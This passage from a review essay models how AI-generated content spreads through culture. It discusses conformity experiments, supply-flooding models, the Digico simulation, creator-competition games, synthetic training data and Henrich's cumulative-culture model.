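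With six lines instead of two, the same 80 per cent majority had an almost certain effect, which fits the theory. Seeing half of people in black shirts suggests a strong preference for black if shirts come in ten colours, but no preference if they come in two. Culture usually offers many options, so experiments with two may underestimate conformity. Conformity would work against a new machine-made tune competing with one universal favourite. But where there are hundreds of human tunes, each with under 1 per cent of the singers, conformity would favour a machine-made hit with 10 per cent, because it is already the most common tune.

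Two earlier studies, by Julie Coultas and by Kimmo Eriksson and Coultas, suggested no conformist bias. Muthukrishna and colleagues find them hard to compare with their own work on lines, partly because the earlier tasks had no right answer and no reward for performance. The earlier studies are therefore a poor test of a theory about useful skills, but arguably a better guide to ballads, since songs have no correct answer either. In the drawing game that Fay and colleagues modelled, players tended to keep their own signs. That finding concerns a different sense of conformity, but it is also a reason not to assume that people readily adopt what those around them do.

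Conformity may depend on who makes up the majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 repetition of Asch's experiment in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. People who know that machines produced most of the songs in a feed might likewise give that majority less weight, although the experiment did not involve machines.

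The experiment in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a market for culture. In it, 1,008 people made small black-and-white pictures in 128 separate markets. Each participant saw up to 12 recent pictures, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. Participants tried to make pictures that later participants would choose. In half of the markets, participants could also see how often others had already chosen each picture.

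Participants who saw these counts were drawn to the popular pictures, and the markets became less diverse. They had a reason to avoid these pictures, since many similar ones would be competing for attention. A statistical model of their choices found no significant tendency to pick the least popular pictures, though such a tendency might have been misclassified as random choice. Roughly half of the choices still depended on the pictures themselves, whether or not the counts were visible.

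Participants who saw the counts were also less likely to turn a picture into something fundamentally different and more likely to extend a pattern it already had. For most of the experiment, other people rated their pictures as less creative and less aesthetically pleasing, but the gap narrowed or reversed near the end. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that cautious edits hold pictures back while there is much to improve, but help once most changes would make them worse. The experiment shows how a visible count can make people behave like conformists, but because all of the pictures were human-made, it does not show whether people would do the same with a machine's work.

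### When producers lose by resembling one another

Listeners may favor songs that are already popular while songwriters try to make theirs different. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who have a reason to avoid common choices. He starts from the finding that people who use AI tools tend to produce similar things, and asks whether this would last if resembling a competitor put producers at a disadvantage.

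In the game, each producer uses an AI tool to make one of many types of content. A type has a value v, which a producer earns in full if nobody else makes the same type. If C producers make it, each earns v/C^γ, where γ sets how much crowding reduces earnings. With γ = 1, they split the value equally. Producers who use the same tool can make its output more or less varied, but they can't change how it ranks answers. This assumption represents how a tool pushes its users towards the same ideas.

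Suppose two producers can each write a romantic song worth 3 or a comic one worth 2, and γ = 1. If both always write the romantic song, they get 1.5 each, and either would do better by switching to the comic one. If a producer's rival writes the romantic song with probability x, a romantic song earns the producer 3(1 − x/2) on average and a comic one earns 1 + x. These are equal when x = 0.8, so at equilibrium each producer writes the comic song a fifth of the time.

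Audiences would benefit from more variety than that, since the combined value of the types that somebody makes is highest when x = 0.6. Producers provide too little variety because one who switches to the romantic song gains partly by taking value from the other. Raghavan proves that, in general, the equilibrium is never more diverse than the best outcome for society, although more competitors or a heavier penalty for crowding makes it more diverse. Equilibrium always provides at least half of the greatest possible value.

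He tested the predictions with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something in a category, such as a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The simulated players used six small language models. When playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 per cent. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama 3.1 because its less obvious answers were more often correct. Changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. In a similar contest to produce app icons, the image generator that was best on its own did not drive out the other three.

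Raghavan concludes that AI-driven sameness is unlikely to persist in competitive markets. This depends on the penalty for resemblance, which he assumes rather than measures. Gautheron and colleagues' participants were also competing to be chosen, yet visible popularity made their markets more alike. Producers diversify when a crowded style is poorly rewarded, which may not be the case if audiences favor familiar work.

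The game also has no human producers, so it models variety only within machine-made content. One could extend it by treating a human composer as a tool with a different ranking of ideas. Raghavan shows that any imperfect tool can lose part of a sufficiently competitive market to some other tool, and this result does not depend on the other tool being a machine. Humans could therefore hold a niche even if their work were less valuable on average. But they would have higher costs, which the game leaves out, and AI developers would have the same incentive to fill the niche.

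### Where each case applies

Conformity is most plausible for variants that are more useful when others share them, such as words, spellings and technical standards. Newberry and Plotkin point out that there are millions of first names and hundreds of dog breeds but virtually one word for baseball. A machine-made phrase would be hard to introduce into such a domain and, once established, might be very hard to remove. Where people can easily see results, as with a chess opening or a recipe, s probably matters more than D.

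People are more likely to prefer the rare when they want to be noticed, as with clothing, brand names and job applications. Raghavan cites recruiters who complain that AI-written résumés look exactly the same. Music probably involves both copying the common and seeking the rare. Gautheron and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Salganik and others in which showing listeners which songs were popular made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. But the same listeners may want next year's hits to sound different.

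Measuring how fast the machine-made variant's odds grow at different shares could replace these guesses. In the small-effects model, the odds grow by a proportion of about s + D(2p − 1) each round. Plotted against the share p, this growth is a straight line with a slope of 2D and a value of s at p = ½. The line is flat under content bias alone, rises under conformity and falls under a taste for the rare. For example, if the odds grew by 2 per cent a round at a share of 30 per cent and by 14 per cent at a share of 60 per cent, D would be 0.2 and s would be 0.1.

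A single history of rising shares would not be enough to identify conformity, however. AI systems have improved while their output has become more common, so s has probably risen along with p, and a rising s would look like conformity. A platform that ranks songs by popularity would have the same effect even if its users had no conformist bias. Comparing many communities at the same date would help separate conformity from improvements in AI, and comparing feeds with and without popularity rankings would help separate it from the effect of the rankings.

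Such comparisons need to analyze each community separately, because conformity and a taste for the rare could produce the same average. If 100 towns all began near the threshold, conformity would leave some with almost no machine-made tunes and others with almost nothing else, while a taste for the rare would bring them all to a similar mix. Differences in taste could also split the towns, so researchers would need to know where each one started. For songs, this means recording what people in each place sing or save over several years.

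## Volume and speed: when supply outweighs preference

In the examples so far, singers learned mostly from one another, so a tune that people liked less could spread only through luck, a respected singer or an existing majority. But an AI system can also keep adding new tunes from outside. According to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, ChatGPT wrote all 445 of the books that Bill Johns has on sale at Amazon. Some have never sold a copy, yet Johns tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows. A large enough supply can outweigh a preference for human work, and a small change to the earlier model shows how large it has to be.

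### How much supply it takes

Suppose, again as an illustration, that singers like machine-made tunes for "The Two Brothers" less than human ones by a proportion k, so that s = −k. (In the discussion of labels, k was the fraction of learners who know the source.) In each round, a fraction m of learners take up a tune that the AI system has just released, perhaps because a café was playing it. This m is the machine injection rate. Everyone else draws a lottery ticket as before, and nobody writes new human tunes. The human share in the next round is then

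1 − p′ = (1 − m)(1 − p)/(1 − kp)

It stops changing when 1 − m equals 1 − kp, which happens at

p = m/k

With k = 0.1 and m = 0.02, the machine-made share settles at 20 per cent. Starting from zero, it reaches 10 per cent in 7 rounds and 19 per cent in 33. If m is at least as large as k, the human share keeps falling until it disappears. With m = 0.12, human tunes lose half of the singers in 7 rounds and fall to 1 per cent after about 127, although every singer who compares the tunes prefers the human ones.

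The formula has the same form as c/(−s), the result for singers who had an AI system rework their tunes. Both processes switch a fixed fraction of people to machine-made content in each round, whether or not they would have chosen it. Population geneticists use a similar formula for an island that receives a steady flow of badly adapted migrants.

This version favours new machine-made tunes by assuming that anyone who hears one adopts it. If learners instead discount new tunes as much as old ones, the share settles at about 18 per cent rather than 20. The threshold for a takeover is still m = k.

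People write new tunes too. Let h be the fraction of learners who take up a new human tune in each round. If nobody has a preference, then

p′ = m + (1 − m − h)p

and the share settles at

p = m/(m + h)

The starting share no longer affects the final share. With m at 2 per cent and h at 1 per cent, machine-made tunes eventually reach two thirds of the singers, and they get halfway from their starting share to that level in about 23 rounds. So without a preference, the share of singers with machine-made tunes eventually matches the machine-made share of the new tunes people meet. Human injection also prevents a complete takeover. With k = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the human share would fall to zero if h were zero, but it settles at about 14 per cent if h is 0.02.

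Both rates count what people meet, so the many AI tracks uploaded to Deezer add little to m, because people rarely play them.

Books show the effect of volume more clearly. Krass describes *Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books*, a study of 14,419 self-published genre books sold on Amazon between 2023 and mid-2026. In 20 per cent of the titles, a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. These titles made up 12 per cent of the copies sold and about 11 per cent of the revenue. On average, each sold a little over half as many copies as the other books, but there were enough of them to take that share of the market.

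*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a separate study of the book market, found that books containing AI text were used less, but that most of the difference came from which authors used AI. Weak sales therefore do not show that readers disliked the AI text. Monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text.

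The Amazon researchers concluded that AI took revenue and top ranks from other books through volume alone. From January 2023 to March 2026, the total catalogue of books in their sample grew 38-fold, while quarterly sales grew only 7-fold. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the catalogue is a running total and would have outgrown quarterly sales to some extent anyway. A better sign of displacement is that books with no AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text was most common. This is still only a correlation, since the genres that attract AI authors may differ in other ways.

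### Flooding a conformist town

Conformity protects whatever is common, so one might expect it to protect human tunes from a flood. It does so only up to a point. Suppose nobody has a preference, nobody writes new human tunes, and learners conform with strength D. Adding injection to the conformist rule gives a steady share wherever

Dp(1 − 2p) = m/(1 − m)

The left-hand side is largest at p = ¼, where it equals D/8. Conformity can therefore hold back the machine-made tunes only if m/(1 − m) is at most D/8. With D = 0.2, m can be at most about 2.4 per cent.

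At m = 2 per cent, a machine-made share that starts at zero settles at 14 per cent. If something else pushes the share above 36 per cent, it keeps rising until no human tunes are left. At m = 3 per cent, a share that starts at zero keeps rising without settling, passing half after about 65 rounds and 99 per cent about 30 rounds later.

This kind of takeover is hard to recognise while it is happening. The share of machine-made tunes spends about 39 of the first 65 rounds between 15 and 35 per cent, and at 25 per cent it gains less than half a point per round. A researcher who measured it then could reasonably conclude that it had stabilised.

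Adding a few new human tunes does little to prevent a takeover. If they make up 1 per cent of the tunes people hear, the limit on m rises only from 2.4 to about 2.8 per cent. After a takeover, new human tunes would have to exceed the same 2.4 per cent of what people hear to break the machine-made majority, even if the AI system stopped releasing tunes altogether.

If singers also dislike machine-made tunes, with k = 0.1, conformity helps the human majority withstand a small inflow of these tunes but makes it more vulnerable to a large one. At m = 2 per cent, the machine-made share settles at about 8 per cent with conformity and 20 per cent without it. As m rises, the human share without conformity declines smoothly and reaches zero only at m = 10 per cent. With D = 0.2, the human share is still about 60 per cent when m is just under 6 per cent, but any further increase in m eventually takes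 it to zero.

### Digico

These formulas leave out the people and programs that decide what to post. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates them in a model called Digico. Thirty agents, 10 standing for AI systems and 20 for people, each run a channel on an imaginary video platform. Each agent is a small neural network, not a language model, that takes in the messages it has seen and outputs a number. An agent's belief is a whole number from 0 to 9, representing a position on some contentious issue. Its messages are also numbers from 0 to 9 and need not match its belief.

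At each step, every agent posts its message and sees four from others. It is more likely to see messages from agents close to it in an abstract social space and from agents with high influence scores. It may then adopt a belief it has seen, and is most likely to do so if that belief is near its own and it gives the sender a lot of weight. Finally, an agent earns a point whenever another agent sees its message, and loses a tenth of a point for each unit of distance between its message and its belief.

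After 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the networks to resemble those that scored best. It does this separately for the AI agents and for two groups of ten humans. Beliefs carry over unchanged, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times.

Bossens and colleagues gave the AI agents various advantages. Human agents could post only every second step, or their networks could evolve only every fifth generation. The AI agents could have higher influence scores, or beliefs that never changed. The table shows the average results.

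| Advantage of the AI agents | AI share of views | Humans holding belief 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| Faster evolution | 36% | 5% |
| Posting twice as often | 49% | 5% |
| More influence | 68% | 4% |
| All three, with beliefs fixed at random | 81% | 10% |
| Beliefs fixed at 0, nothing else | 34% | 48% |
| All three, with beliefs fixed at 0 | 84% | 49% |

With equal abilities, the AI agents got about a third of the views, matching their share of the population, but they got 84 per cent when they had every advantage. That figure depended heavily on the weight the recommendation rule gave to influence. When Bossens and colleagues raised the weight from 0.2 to 5, the AI share rose from 60 to 95 per cent.

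Much of this follows from the set-up. In Digico, a higher influence score means a better chance of being shown to others, so agents with more influence were bound to get more views. The effect of posting more often can mostly be explained by counting messages. Ten AI agents posting at every step produce as many messages as 20 humans posting at every second step, so m/(m + h) is one half, very near the 49 per cent in the table. Counting doesn't explain everything, since the figure was 60 per cent in a larger run with 300 agents, but it does explain why Bossens and colleagues expect much greater speed to matter so much. If the AI agents posted a thousand times as often as the humans, they would produce 99.8 per cent of the messages.

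Agents in Digico also have no preference for human or machine content, because they cannot tell the two apart. In the notation used here, s = 0 and w = 1. The simulation therefore shows the effects of volume and placement when agents have no preference, but not whether those effects would outweigh a dislike of machine content.

In Digico, evolving five times as often raised the AI share by only about two points, well within the variation between runs. Digico's agents can vary only a number from 0 to 9, which leaves them little to discover, so a real system that learns quickly what people click on might gain much more.

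#### Views and beliefs

In the propaganda runs, Bossens and colleagues fixed the AI agents' beliefs at 0, one end of the scale, and counted how many humans ended up there. The share rose from 5 per cent when the AI agents had no advantages to 49 per cent when they had all of them. Nearly all of the rise came from fixing the beliefs. AI agents with fixed beliefs and a third of the views brought 48 per cent of humans to belief 0, and raising their share of views to 84 per cent hardly increased that figure.

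Stubbornness predictably matters in a model of copying. If ten of 100 singers never give up a machine-made tune and the other 90 copy at random, only the human tune can die out. The machine-made tune therefore eventually wins, even though nobody prefers it. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review models of cooperation with a similar feature, in which a small fraction of agents with fixed behaviour can shift a whole population that adapts. They still regard modelling machine culture as largely future work.

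The 49 per cent is an average over four rules for how people chose whom to trust, and the results varied widely between them. The share of humans who ended at belief 0 was 72 per cent when the weight each agent gave to the others never changed, 35 per cent when agents gave more weight to those who scored well, and 22 per cent when the weights changed at random. The highest share, 85 per cent, came from runs in which each agent also ignored half of the channels and kept those most likely to sway it.

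In the run with 300 agents, the AI agents still got about 80 per cent of the views, but only 12 per cent of humans ended at belief 0, slightly more than the 10 per cent expected by chance. Bossens and colleagues attribute this to people hearing from more sources. Another explanation is that beliefs had barely begun to change. The average share of humans at belief 0 was identical to four decimal places across the conditions with no advantages, faster evolution, more posting and more influence, as one would expect if most humans still held their starting beliefs. Copying changes large populations slowly, so a longer run might have ended differently.

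### A contest in which machines need people

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, using an economic model called the Tullock contest. Contestants choose how much effort to spend, and each one's expected share of the prize equals their share of the total effort. Here the prize is an audience's attention. Human creators decide how much content to make, adjusted for quality, and each extra piece is harder to make than the last. Attention is divided in proportion to output, much as in Digico.

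The new element is a contestant whose strength depends on everyone else's. If s_h is the total output of the human creators, then

AI output = α × s_h^β

where α measures how efficiently the AI system uses its data and β, between 0 and 1, how much it gains from more of it. Without human output, AI output is zero. The audience also grows with human output, according to a similar power, γ.

Yao and colleagues prove that the contest has exactly one stable outcome if β is at least as large as γ. The reason is easiest to see from what a unit of human content earns, which is the audience divided by all content:

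μ × s_h^γ / (s_h + α × s_h^β)

where μ is the popularity of the topic. In the default settings of their simulations, μ is 100, α is 1, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. When human output is 100, a unit earns about 1.4. If discouraged creators cut their output to 10, it earns about 9, and at an output of 1 it earns 50. The fewer people create, the weaker the AI system becomes and the better creating pays, so some of them always find it worthwhile. Had AI output stayed where it was when human output was 100, a unit would earn only about 6 at an output of 1.

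People may not keep most of the audience even when the outcome is "stable". With the same settings, the AI share of content rises from 14 to 50 per cent as human output falls from 100 to 1. Yao and colleagues are encouraged by a theorem that a stronger AI system changes total human output by at most a constant factor. But the guaranteed minimum for human output shrinks roughly in proportion to a root of 1/(1 + α), so a much more efficient system could leave little human work.

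In a second version of the contest, every creator can use AI for free instead of working by hand. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose one of two creators switches to AI. The other faces stiffer competition and does less, which leaves the AI system with worse data, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The second then switches to AI, and the cycle starts again.

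With a single topic, and under a condition on the two exponents, a stable outcome does exist in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the rest do not. As the number of creators outgrows the audience, the fraction using AI approaches 100 per cent. In simulations with 100 creators, improving the AI system reduced the total output and earnings of those working by hand, but each of the few who remained did better than before. In simulations of the first version with five topics, a strong enough AI system pushed human creators from popular topics into niches. By most of the measures used here, such coexistence would be near-total displacement.

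Some evidence supports the prediction that people cut back. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* examines Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a primary tool posted significantly less, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists, who need a consistent style from one image to the next, cut back less. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that AI images crowded out the production of other images on an image marketplace, while the overall quality and variety of the available images rose.

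Books look different so far. Reimers and Waldfogel found that previously active authors released more books in total, while their output of books written without AI stayed stable. Where people do produce less, the injection model understates the rise in the machine-made share because it holds h fixed. If m rises from 2 to 6 per cent while h stays at 2 per cent, the machine-made share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If h also falls to 1 per cent, the share rises to about 86 per cent.

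### Whether machines still need new human work

Digico's AI agents keep posting at the same rate whatever the human agents do, whereas in the contest, AI output falls with human output and stops without it. Yao and colleagues justified this dependence by citing research from 2023 in which training on too much synthetic data, for instance more than half, made models collapse.

Developers have since begun using synthetic text on a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of it. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web text, so their original source was largely human. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise reports avoiding a problem with synthetic text by always mixing it with the original data.

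The most direct test is *It's All Training* (2026), which presents language models trained only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens in all. Other language models generated the text, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One of the models, with about 600 million parameters, scored 4.7 points below the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones, despite far less training. It did much worse on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

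A small body of human writing can therefore support a lot of training. Human text was still indispensable, however, both as the source articles and as training data for the models that rewrote them. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines synthetic data that isn't derived from human text, such as sequences of nested brackets and patterns generated by simple computational rules. When natural text was scarcest, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of it worked better than first training a model on any of these kinds of synthetic data.

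Generative models still depend on human work, but mainly on work that already exists. The contest rests on the stronger assumption that they depend on what people are producing now. If every songwriter stopped writing tomorrow, the songs in the training data would still be there.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the town has 1,000 performances of the ballad to give out each year, and a tune is worth writing only if it gets at least 10, so there is room for 100 tunes. People write new ones until that room is filled. If the AI system releases five tunes for every new human one, about 17 of the 100 are human. Making the system more productive lowers that number but never to zero, because the system releases tunes only when people write new ones. Now suppose the system can also learn from an archive of 20 old human tunes that nobody performs any more, and releases five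 for each of those too. These 100 tunes fill all the room, so no new human tune is worth writing.

Archives go out of date faster in some parts of culture than in others. A system that writes news or imitates current slang needs recent material, so the contest's assumption is fairly sound there. For ballads or romance novels, decades of old work may be enough, so Digico's assumption that machines keep producing without new human work seems closer to the truth.

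People may also keep a place for a reason unrelated to training. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models an AI system whose output does not depend on what people make, but which covers some kinds of content much more than others. If the platform does nothing, most creators adopt AI, which floods some parts of the market and leaves niches short of content. A person who works by hand in one of these niches has few rivals, so the work can earn enough to cover its cost. This protection lasts only as long as the gaps do, and the model assumes that creators make no real effort to steer the AI system towards the neglected niches.

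Creators may lose their audience even when AI systems need their new work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside AI content trained on it, and assumes that the AI system earns nothing without their data. If the platform doesn't pay for the data, it has to price the creators' work so that both sell enough to stay. If it does pay, the weaker creator can stay without selling anything, and in equilibrium she does. Her new work is then used only to train the AI system, and her former customers buy the AI content instead.

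## Loss of variation and the growth of culture over generations

Real traditions can improve over time, unlike the tunes for "The Two Brothers" in the example so far, which only compete for singers. A singer learns the ballad from the best performer she can find, changes something, and occasionally ends up with a version worth copying. Over generations, these changes can build up into skills and works that nobody could have invented alone, which researchers call cumulative culture. This process depends on variation, since every improvement starts with someone doing something differently. AI could therefore make most people's work better and still slow the growth of culture if it also made their work more alike.

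### Copying the best singer

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built the standard model of this process to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools had become rarer over several thousand years and then disappeared from the archaeological record. Henrich argued that the island had too few people to maintain its most difficult skills.

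In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than that person. The likeliest result is a shortfall of α, and β measures how widely the results spread around it. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a lucky mistake or experiment occasionally makes a learner better than the person she copied. The next generation then copies her. Average skill changes in each generation by

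−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The second term is the distance by which the best of N learners can expect to beat the likeliest result. It grows with the number of learners and with the spread of their results. (This α and β have nothing to do with the symbols in the contest between human creators and an AI system.)

Suppose that 1,000 singers learn the ballad in each generation, with α = 7 and β = 1 on an arbitrary scale of skill. Henrich used the same N as a rough figure for Tasmania, where he estimated that about 1,000 of the 4,000 inhabitants would have shared any one craft. Suppose also that light use of AI cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while heavy use halves both.

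| AI use | α | β | Median singer's shortfall | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 6.6 | +0.49 |
| Light | 5.6 | 0.95 | 5.3 | +1.51 |
| Heavy | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | +0.24 |

Heavy use of AI brings the typical singer closest to the best performer of the previous generation but gives the slowest growth. A singer's chance of surpassing that performer is about 0.09 per cent, the same as without AI, but any improvement she makes is only half as large. If two populations started from the same best performer, the median singer in the heavy-use population would stay ahead of the median singer without AI for 14 generations before falling behind.

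AI slows growth whenever the proportional cut in β, divided by the proportional cut in α, exceeds α/[β(0.577 + ln N)]. In the example this threshold is 0.94, so halving both, which gives a ratio of 1, slows growth. With a million singers the threshold would be 0.49, because a large population has more chances of a rare success and so loses more when AI narrows the spread. Some kinds of AI use could reverse growth. If AI cut the error by 20 per cent but halved the spread, skill would fall by 1.9 per generation, and preventing a decline would take about 41,000 singers instead of about 620.

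### AI as complement or substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to this model in much the same way. Someone who uses AI as a complement asks it for suggestions but produces most of the work herself. Someone who uses it as a substitute gives it a short instruction and presents or edits the result. Zhong and colleagues assume that both uses reduce α and β, and that substitution reduces each more.

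People in the model also copy one another's strategies for using AI. Each person meets another at random and is more likely to switch to that person's strategy the more skilled the other is. At the setting listed in the supplement, someone who meets a person 0.17 more skilled has about an 85 per cent chance of switching.

In the first simulation, one population started with 10 per cent complement users and another with 10 per cent substitute users, and the rest used no AI. The substitute population had the higher median skill at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. Under the formula, the crossover would happen almost immediately if everyone already used AI, so much of the delay probably comes from the time AI use took to spread.

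The two strategies compete directly in a second analysis, which uses replicator dynamics. This is a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which

rate of change of a strategy's share = its share × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff)

A person's payoff is her skill after learning. With the supplement's α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the cuts from the first simulation, the average learner falls short of the best performer by 0.71 without AI, 0.53 with AI as a complement and 0.36 with AI as a substitute. While most people use no AI, both AI strategies have above-average payoffs and spread. Once non-users are rare, complement use has a below-average payoff and declines. Only substitution survives. Changing the learning parameters altered the speed of this process but not its outcome.

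Variation is a shared resource. A substitute user still copies the best performer, whose skill may owe a lot to people who experimented without AI. The user benefits from their variation and adds little of her own, while the narrower range harms everyone who learns later.

### Groups that keep to themselves

Cultural group selection can favour using AI as a complement over using it as a substitute. A practice that puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group can still spread if groups that have it do better and others imitate them or lose ground to them. Zhong and colleagues modelled 1,000 people in three groups. One group began without AI, one with 10 per cent complement users and one with 10 per cent substitute users. A person considering a change of strategy met someone from her own group with probability 0.85, and otherwise someone from the whole population. Complement use became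 dominant in all three groups, whereas substitute use prevailed when there were no group boundaries.

That result comes from a single run. When Zhong and colleagues varied the within-group probability and repeated the simulation 100 times, complement use took over only above about 0.9. Below that, it sometimes rose by chance before substitution displaced it. Complement use may have succeeded in the run at 0.85 by chance, or because AI had different effects in that run. The paper's stated values differ between simulations, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the growth the formula implies for each strategy on its own, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000. Without AI, growth would be 2.74.

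| Simulation | Complement cuts α and β by | Substitute cuts α and β by | Growth: complement, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover after 18 generations | 20% and 5% | 50% and 50% | 2.76, 1.37 |
| Group run at 0.85 | 20% and 40% | 20% and 50% | 1.45, 1.07 |
| Sweep of within-group learning | 20% and 50% | 30% and 75% | 1.07, 0.24 |

The values for the group run can't be right as printed. If both strategies cut α equally, substitution gives individuals no advantage, so it should not have won in the population without groups. A labelling error that put the four numbers in the wrong order would explain this. Complement use would then cut both quantities by 20 per cent, while substitution would cut α by 40 per cent and β by 50 per cent.

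With the values used for the sweep, the formula implies that a population that used AI only as a complement would improve less than half as fast as one without AI. Group selection in that case preserves the less damaging kind of AI use. The complement does no harm only in the first row, where its gain over no AI is less than 1 per cent.

Group boundaries also have a stronger effect in this model than they could have on most culture today. People in the model learn about AI use from other groups, but they look for the best performer only in their own. A group of substitute users therefore can't borrow the songs or techniques that a more varied group has developed. It could do so online, and the varied group would then lose much of the advantage that makes others imitate it. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and diversity among AI models.

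### How much depends on the assumptions

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative validation and that researchers have cited Henrich's model more often than they have tested it. Their own model fixes the effect of AI in advance, although developers might respond to growing sameness by making their systems more varied. It includes one general AI system, ignores differences in users' expertise, and doesn't distinguish between learning from others and learning alone. If AI speeds up each round of learning, culture could reach a very high level before it stalls, and by then new technology might have solved the problem.

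According to the inequality in the supplement, complement use beats substitution over a wider range of conditions as the population grows. A remark in the same supplement could mislead readers on this point, because it suggests that larger populations leave more room for substitution since they can tolerate losing more variance. A large population may indeed keep improving despite the loss, but this doesn't mean that substitution is better than complement use.

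In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, the archaeologists Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out that the original result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. If learners copy their parents or the majority instead, population size has no such effect on skill. They cite studies of small-scale societies in which people learn mainly from their parents, and add that a group can make up for lost talent by practising more.

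In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction of the time, the formula is multiplied by that fraction, which slows change but doesn't reverse its direction. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. I find their algebra convincing, and copying the best is easier to imagine on a platform that ranks performers than in a scattered population of foragers. But such a ranking may reflect popularity rather than skill.

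The shape of the distribution matters more for AI. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses a suggestion that the result might be an artefact of the Gumbel curve, whose long upper tail makes very good accidental results fairly common. The worked example is sensitive to the choice of curve. If the singers' results followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, skill would fall by about 2.3 per generation without AI and by about 1.1 with either light or heavy use. Heavy use would then do no harm, because halving both the error and the spread would halve the decline.

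### Whether AI narrows what people make

Experiments give some support to the two assumptions that AI raises the average and reduces the spread. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser found that giving writers story ideas from an AI system led evaluators to judge individual stories as more creative, but made different writers' stories more alike. Later experiments have looked at when this happens.

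Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever taken. One group worked without AI, another saw five AI-generated metaphors before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphors and received AI help only in explaining them. Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor's similarity to the average of the others on the same topic. Among native English speakers, the mean similarity was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 with AI ideas and 0.426 when AI helped only with the explanation. The difference between the first and third groups was too small to distinguish from chance, although AI help made the explanations more alike.

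Non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when they worked alone, but the gap was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. The source of the initial idea also mattered in Li and colleagues' story-writing experiment. A human who wrote from an AI plan or reviewed an AI draft added much less variety than one who planned the story.

These measurements capture similarity of meaning, whereas β in the model is the spread of skill. Songs that all compare time to a river can still differ greatly in quality. The closest evidence on β comes from Dong and Yakura's study, in which 351 evaluators rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing how people had written them. For native speakers, AI ideas raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 points near the top. For non-native speakers, the ideas helped only near the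 bottom. AI therefore improved the weakest work most, as the model assumes.

The effect on the very best work is less clear. As a rough illustration, if the native speakers' ratings followed a Gumbel curve, the gains of 7.5 points at the tenth percentile and 4.5 at the ninetieth would mean that AI ideas improved the best metaphor in pools of up to about 540 writers and made it worse in larger pools. That number is a poor estimate because it is extrapolated from those two percentiles to the extreme top of the distribution. But the calculation shows why an experiment with a few hundred people can find improvement throughout the range without refuting the model.

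Sameness among AI systems is also harder to measure than it seems. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, the river and the weaver. They called this an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, while others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

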